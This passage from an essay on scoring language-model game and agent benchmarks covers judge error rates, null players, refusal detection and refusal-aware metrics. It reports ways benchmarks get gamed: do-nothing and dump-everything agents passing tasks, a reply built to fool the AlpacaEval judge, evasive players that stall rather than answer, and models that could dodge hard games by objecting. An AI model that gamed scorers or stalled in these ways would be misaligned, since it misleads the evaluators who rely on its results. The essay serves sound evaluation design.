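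Relevance checks deal with players that keep talking but say nothing useful. However, small error rates add up over a long game. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good replies, a player that gives ten good replies has about a 40% chance of at least one rejection. If a single rejection lost the game, many players would lose despite giving only good replies.

A more lenient rule can work even with a mediocre judge. Suppose the judge catches only 30% of empty replies, and each verdict is independent of the others:

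| Rejections needed to lose | Honest player loses | Stalling player loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 62% |

A judge that misses one kind of evasion will probably miss it every time, so real verdicts are not independent. Organisers need to test the judge on stalling players before they choose a limit. When the player's job includes serving someone, as a guard's does, a usefulness check is more reliable than a judge of relevance, because the organisers know in advance which requests the player should grant.

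### Splitting the score

*WorkBench* (2024) shows how much a single score can leave out. It gives AI agents 690 office tasks, 122 of which require no action, for example because the condition for scheduling a meeting isn't met. One agent completed 16% of all tasks, but it got 77% of the no-action tasks right and only 2% of the rest. The best agent completed 43% overall, including 75% of the no-action tasks and 36% of the rest.

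An agent that never did anything would presumably pass all 122 no-action tasks and score 18% overall, higher than the agent that tried the tasks and failed most of them.

Separate scores have drawbacks too. They don't produce a ranking, so readers will combine them in their own ways, and each score is based on fewer games. Still, publishing the counts of wins, losses, draws, refusals and rule violations is the best default, because readers can calculate any single score from them but not the reverse.

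### Checking the reasoning during play

None of these remedies shows whether a model won through sound reasoning. GameArena tries to check this by questioning the model after the game, but the model may then work out new answers instead of reporting the reasoning it used. GAMEBoT, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, questions the model before each move.

The researchers divided each of eight games into two or three questions with exact answers. In Surround, two players steer growing lines and try to make each other crash. On every turn, the model must report what is in the four neighbouring squares, list its available moves, and work out whether they lead to a path of at least ten free squares. It writes its answers in a fixed format and then chooses a move. A program computes the correct answers from the state of the game and uses them to mark the model's answers.

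Some of these questions nearly always have the same answer, so a model could achieve high accuracy by repeating it. For these, Lin and colleagues use the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of the cases a model reports that are real with the share of real cases it finds. If the question is whether a winning move exists, a model that always answers no finds none of the winning moves and has an F1 of 0, however often it is right.

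The 17 models' average process scores correlate closely with their average results, at about 0.92, but the two can differ sharply in individual games. In poker, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.47 on the process questions but −0.23 for its results. Lin and colleagues found that it sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet heavily and lost all its chips. Google's older Gemini-Pro scored only 0.10 on the questions but 0.40 for its results, so ranking by results alone would place it well above Llama.

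A process metric doesn't remove the effect of refusals, however. In Checkers, the five models that hardly ever produced a valid move also scored 0.00 on the questions. Organisers would still have to count missing answers to tell unwillingness from poor reasoning.

The questions also change how the model plays. Lin and colleagues' prompts explain strategy as well as asking for intermediate answers. GPT-4o with these prompts won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe against GPT-4o told to output only a move, and lost the other two. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model plays with coaching. It also favours models that reason as the designers expected. Each game needs its own questions and a program to answer them, which is practical for Checkers but much harder for Taboo, where no program can calculate what a good player should infer from a clue. Process metrics are more useful for explaining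 why a model wins or loses than for ranking models.

### Running players with no skill

Organisers can find many scoring problems before publication by running null players in every role. A player that always refuses reveals the refusal value. One that repeats a harmless sentence shows whether the rules catch withholding. One that moves at random shows how much a player can score without skill, including wins from opponents' forfeits. Organisers should publish these scores next to the models' scores, separately for each role.

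The test would have exposed a serious flaw in tau-bench, which measures how well AI agents handle customers' requests in settings such as an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes those if it leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passes only 6% of the shop tasks, because fewer of them are impossible.

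They also describe the opposite kind of null player, one that says everything. A few tau-bench tasks only check whether the reply contains a certain piece of text, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them. Similarly, a player could win a guessing game that accepts any message containing the secret word by reciting a dictionary.

Zhu and colleagues included the test in a checklist for benchmark designers, as an item on reporting the results of trivial agents. SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, tau-bench and four other well-known benchmarks all failed this item. Designers of newer benchmarks have begun to follow the advice. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks involving several online services, reports results for an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and then stops. The agent passed none of the 397 tasks.

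Null players can also reveal mistakes in a benchmark's layout. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models that judge other models' work give the same verdict on a reworded question. The researchers had to withdraw their first version, partly because it always listed the correct option first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. The new version presents each pair in both orders, so the same judge scores 50%.

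A null score also provides a baseline for the models' scores. In one JudgeSense task, judges rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The best of 25 judges agreed with the human rating 45.2% of the time. That is more than double the 20% expected from random guessing, but a judge that always answered "4" would score 34.8%.

Lin and colleagues tested a player that moves at random. It averaged −0.40 across all eight games, below every model, but its −0.01 in Checkers beat 12 of the 17 models, perhaps partly because some opponents couldn't make a legal move. The average alone would have hidden this, so organisers need to report null scores for each game. Lin and colleagues give no process score for the random player. In Pong, every model scored at least 0.51 on the questions, and it is unclear how much of that always giving the same answer would earn.

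If a null player does well, it is better to change the rule or report the affected tasks separately, as *WorkBench* does, than to subtract the null player's score from the models' scores. Subtraction doesn't solve the problem because it would give GPT-4o a score of −3% (35% minus 38%), even though the agent may have earned much of its 35% on tasks that a do-nothing agent fails.

A low null score also doesn't prove that a benchmark is safe from cheating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted constant replies to AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers. Ordinary self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, but a reply designed to confuse the judge about which answer was which reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. The null-player test finds rules that accidentally reward doing nothing, so deliberate attacks are still needed to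 find out whether someone could fool the judge.

### Refusals that nobody counts

Evaluators have to identify refusals before they can void them or report them separately. The simplest detector searches for phrases such as "sorry" and "I can't". It would miss Mistral's evasive questions in GameArena's Taboo and wrongly flag "I can't think of anything except Samoa", which contains a guess.

A list of apologetic phrases can miss stranger forms of refusal. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests on particular topics. One, a Qwen model, began to refuse in computer code. When asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it replied with the "403 Forbidden" message that web servers send when they deny access.

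A language model can read for meaning, but it misses refusals too. Mushtaq and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge and told it to count changes of subject as refusals. Some of the test questions invited prejudice, such as which of two people of different religions had probably planted a bomb. The models often replied that the information given didn't make this clear. The judge frequently failed to count such replies as refusals, though the paper doesn't report how often. For these questions, the researchers switched to asking the judge whether the reply was biased or toxic.

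The judge's mistake is understandable, because "it isn't clear" is also the correct answer to the question about the bomb. Game transcripts are ambiguous in the same way, since a guesser that replies that a clue could mean many things may be avoiding a guess or describing the clue accurately.

Missed refusals can distort a score in either direction. Model A from the opening example won 30 of the 60 games it played and refused 40, so voiding the refusals gives it a score of 50%. If the detector finds only 30 of the 40 refusals, the other ten stay in the statistics. Model A then scores 57% if the rules count those ten as wins and 43% if the rules count them as losses.

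Refusal flags from a model's provider help distinguish some refusals from other failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded flagged refusals separately from replies their program couldn't read. When Claude Sonnet had to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, 24.7% of its replies were flagged refusals and 22.4% were unreadable. A single failure rate of about 47% would have combined two problems that need different remedies. But the flags don't catch replies that politely change the subject.

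In a game, it is often easier to check whether a reply contains a move than to detect a refusal. A program can check whether a chess reply contains a legal move, and a judge can check whether a Taboo reply names a possible answer. Any reply that fails this check is a non-answer, whatever its tone. People can then read a sample of the non-answers to estimate how many are refusals, how many are withholding and how many are formatting errors.

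### Refusal-aware F1

Once refusals have been identified, the correction can be very simple. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents and tests it on questions about long conversations. The usual measure is another form of F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "dark blue bicycle" and the model says "blue bicycle", both of its words are right and it has given two of the three correct words, so its F1 is 0.8. Joshi found that the scoring program could also give credit to a model that refused to answer, even when the question had an answer.

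Refusal-aware F1 removes that credit:

refusal-aware F1 = F1 if the model answers, and 0 if it refuses.

Refusal-aware F1 scores a refusal as 0 when the question has an answer. But refusing is correct for 446 of the 1,986 questions in the LoCoMo benchmark, which are adversarial. If those refusals earned full marks, a program that refused everything would score 22% overall, despite scoring 0 on the other 1,540 questions. Joshi therefore recommends tracking refusal rates separately, and uses refusal-aware F1 to find faults in the system rather than as its main score.

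The measure depends on detecting refusals correctly. It also encourages guessing, like the question-answering tests that give nothing for "I don't know".

The same idea could be applied to GameArena's Taboo by counting a win only if the model names the secret word. Mistral would then get no credit for its evasive questions, but a model that answered all five questions fully and avoided the word through good judgement would get no credit either.

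### When saying little is the skill

Avoiding a word while giving real answers takes skill, and so does keeping a password. A benchmark that penalized all withholding could not measure either skill. The rules of the party game The Chameleon test concealment but still penalize silence.

All the players see the same list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player says a single word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick the wrong player, or if it is caught but guesses the secret word. The others must therefore reveal enough to recognise one another but not so much that the chameleon can work out the word. If a player who knew the word refused to speak while the rest gave good clues, the group would probably take that player for the chameleon.

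*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) calculates how often the informed players would win if their clues revealed nothing about the word. With four players and 16 words, they could all vote for the same player regardless of the clues. They would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess the wrong word 15 times out of 16, so they would win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%, of games.

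Every model they tested did worse. These are the results when the same model played all four roles, from 100 games each:

| Model | Chameleon caught | Informed players win |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 11% |

GPT-5 was good at finding the chameleon, but every chameleon that was caught still guessed the secret word, because the clues gave far too much away. In a separate check with GPT-4.1, the first informed player's word alone let the chameleon guess the secret word about 85% of the time.

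Telling the models to be cryptic made little difference. Karabag and colleagues then adjusted the internal activity of the two open models, Llama and Qwen, to make them more secretive. Their win rates rose to 11% and 18%, still below 23%. With 100 games, though, the gap between 18% and 23% could be due to chance.

Silence still has some value in this game, but Karabag and colleagues describe a better strategy, in which each player names a smaller set of words that still includes the secret. The chameleon has to do the same without knowing the secret, and it gives itself away if it leaves the secret out. With four players and 15 words, their formula guarantees the informed players a win rate of at least 33%. The strategy requires an agreed code, which the tested models didn't have, so it shows what the rules allow, not what a model should be expected to achieve. Designers can compare skilled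 play with silence in any game of secrets. If a good player can score clearly higher than a silent one, a high score is evidence of skill.

### Reporting a justified refusal

An airline agent should sometimes refuse a request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In tau-bench, an agent that checks the rules and declines gets the same score as one that does nothing. Test designers can distinguish the two by pairing each such request with a nearly identical one that the agent should carry out, such as a change to a refundable ticket, and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses then scores 0, as does one that always complies.

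A model may object to its role in a game, such as tricking another system into revealing a password. A win rate can't show whether that objection is justified, because that is a question about values. Organisers can decide before the first match which roles or requests a model may decline, and record those refusals as a separate outcome with no win for either side. The decision should depend on the task and not on the reason the model gives, or a model could avoid any difficult game by objecting.

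Suppose the organisers accept 25 of Model A's 40 refusals as justified. They would report 30 wins, 30 losses, 25 justified refusals and 15 other refusals. Model A's conditional skill is still 50%. Leaving out the justified refusals and counting the other 15 as losses gives 30 wins in 75 games, or 40%. A reader who disagrees with the organisers can count those 25 games as losses too and get 30%.
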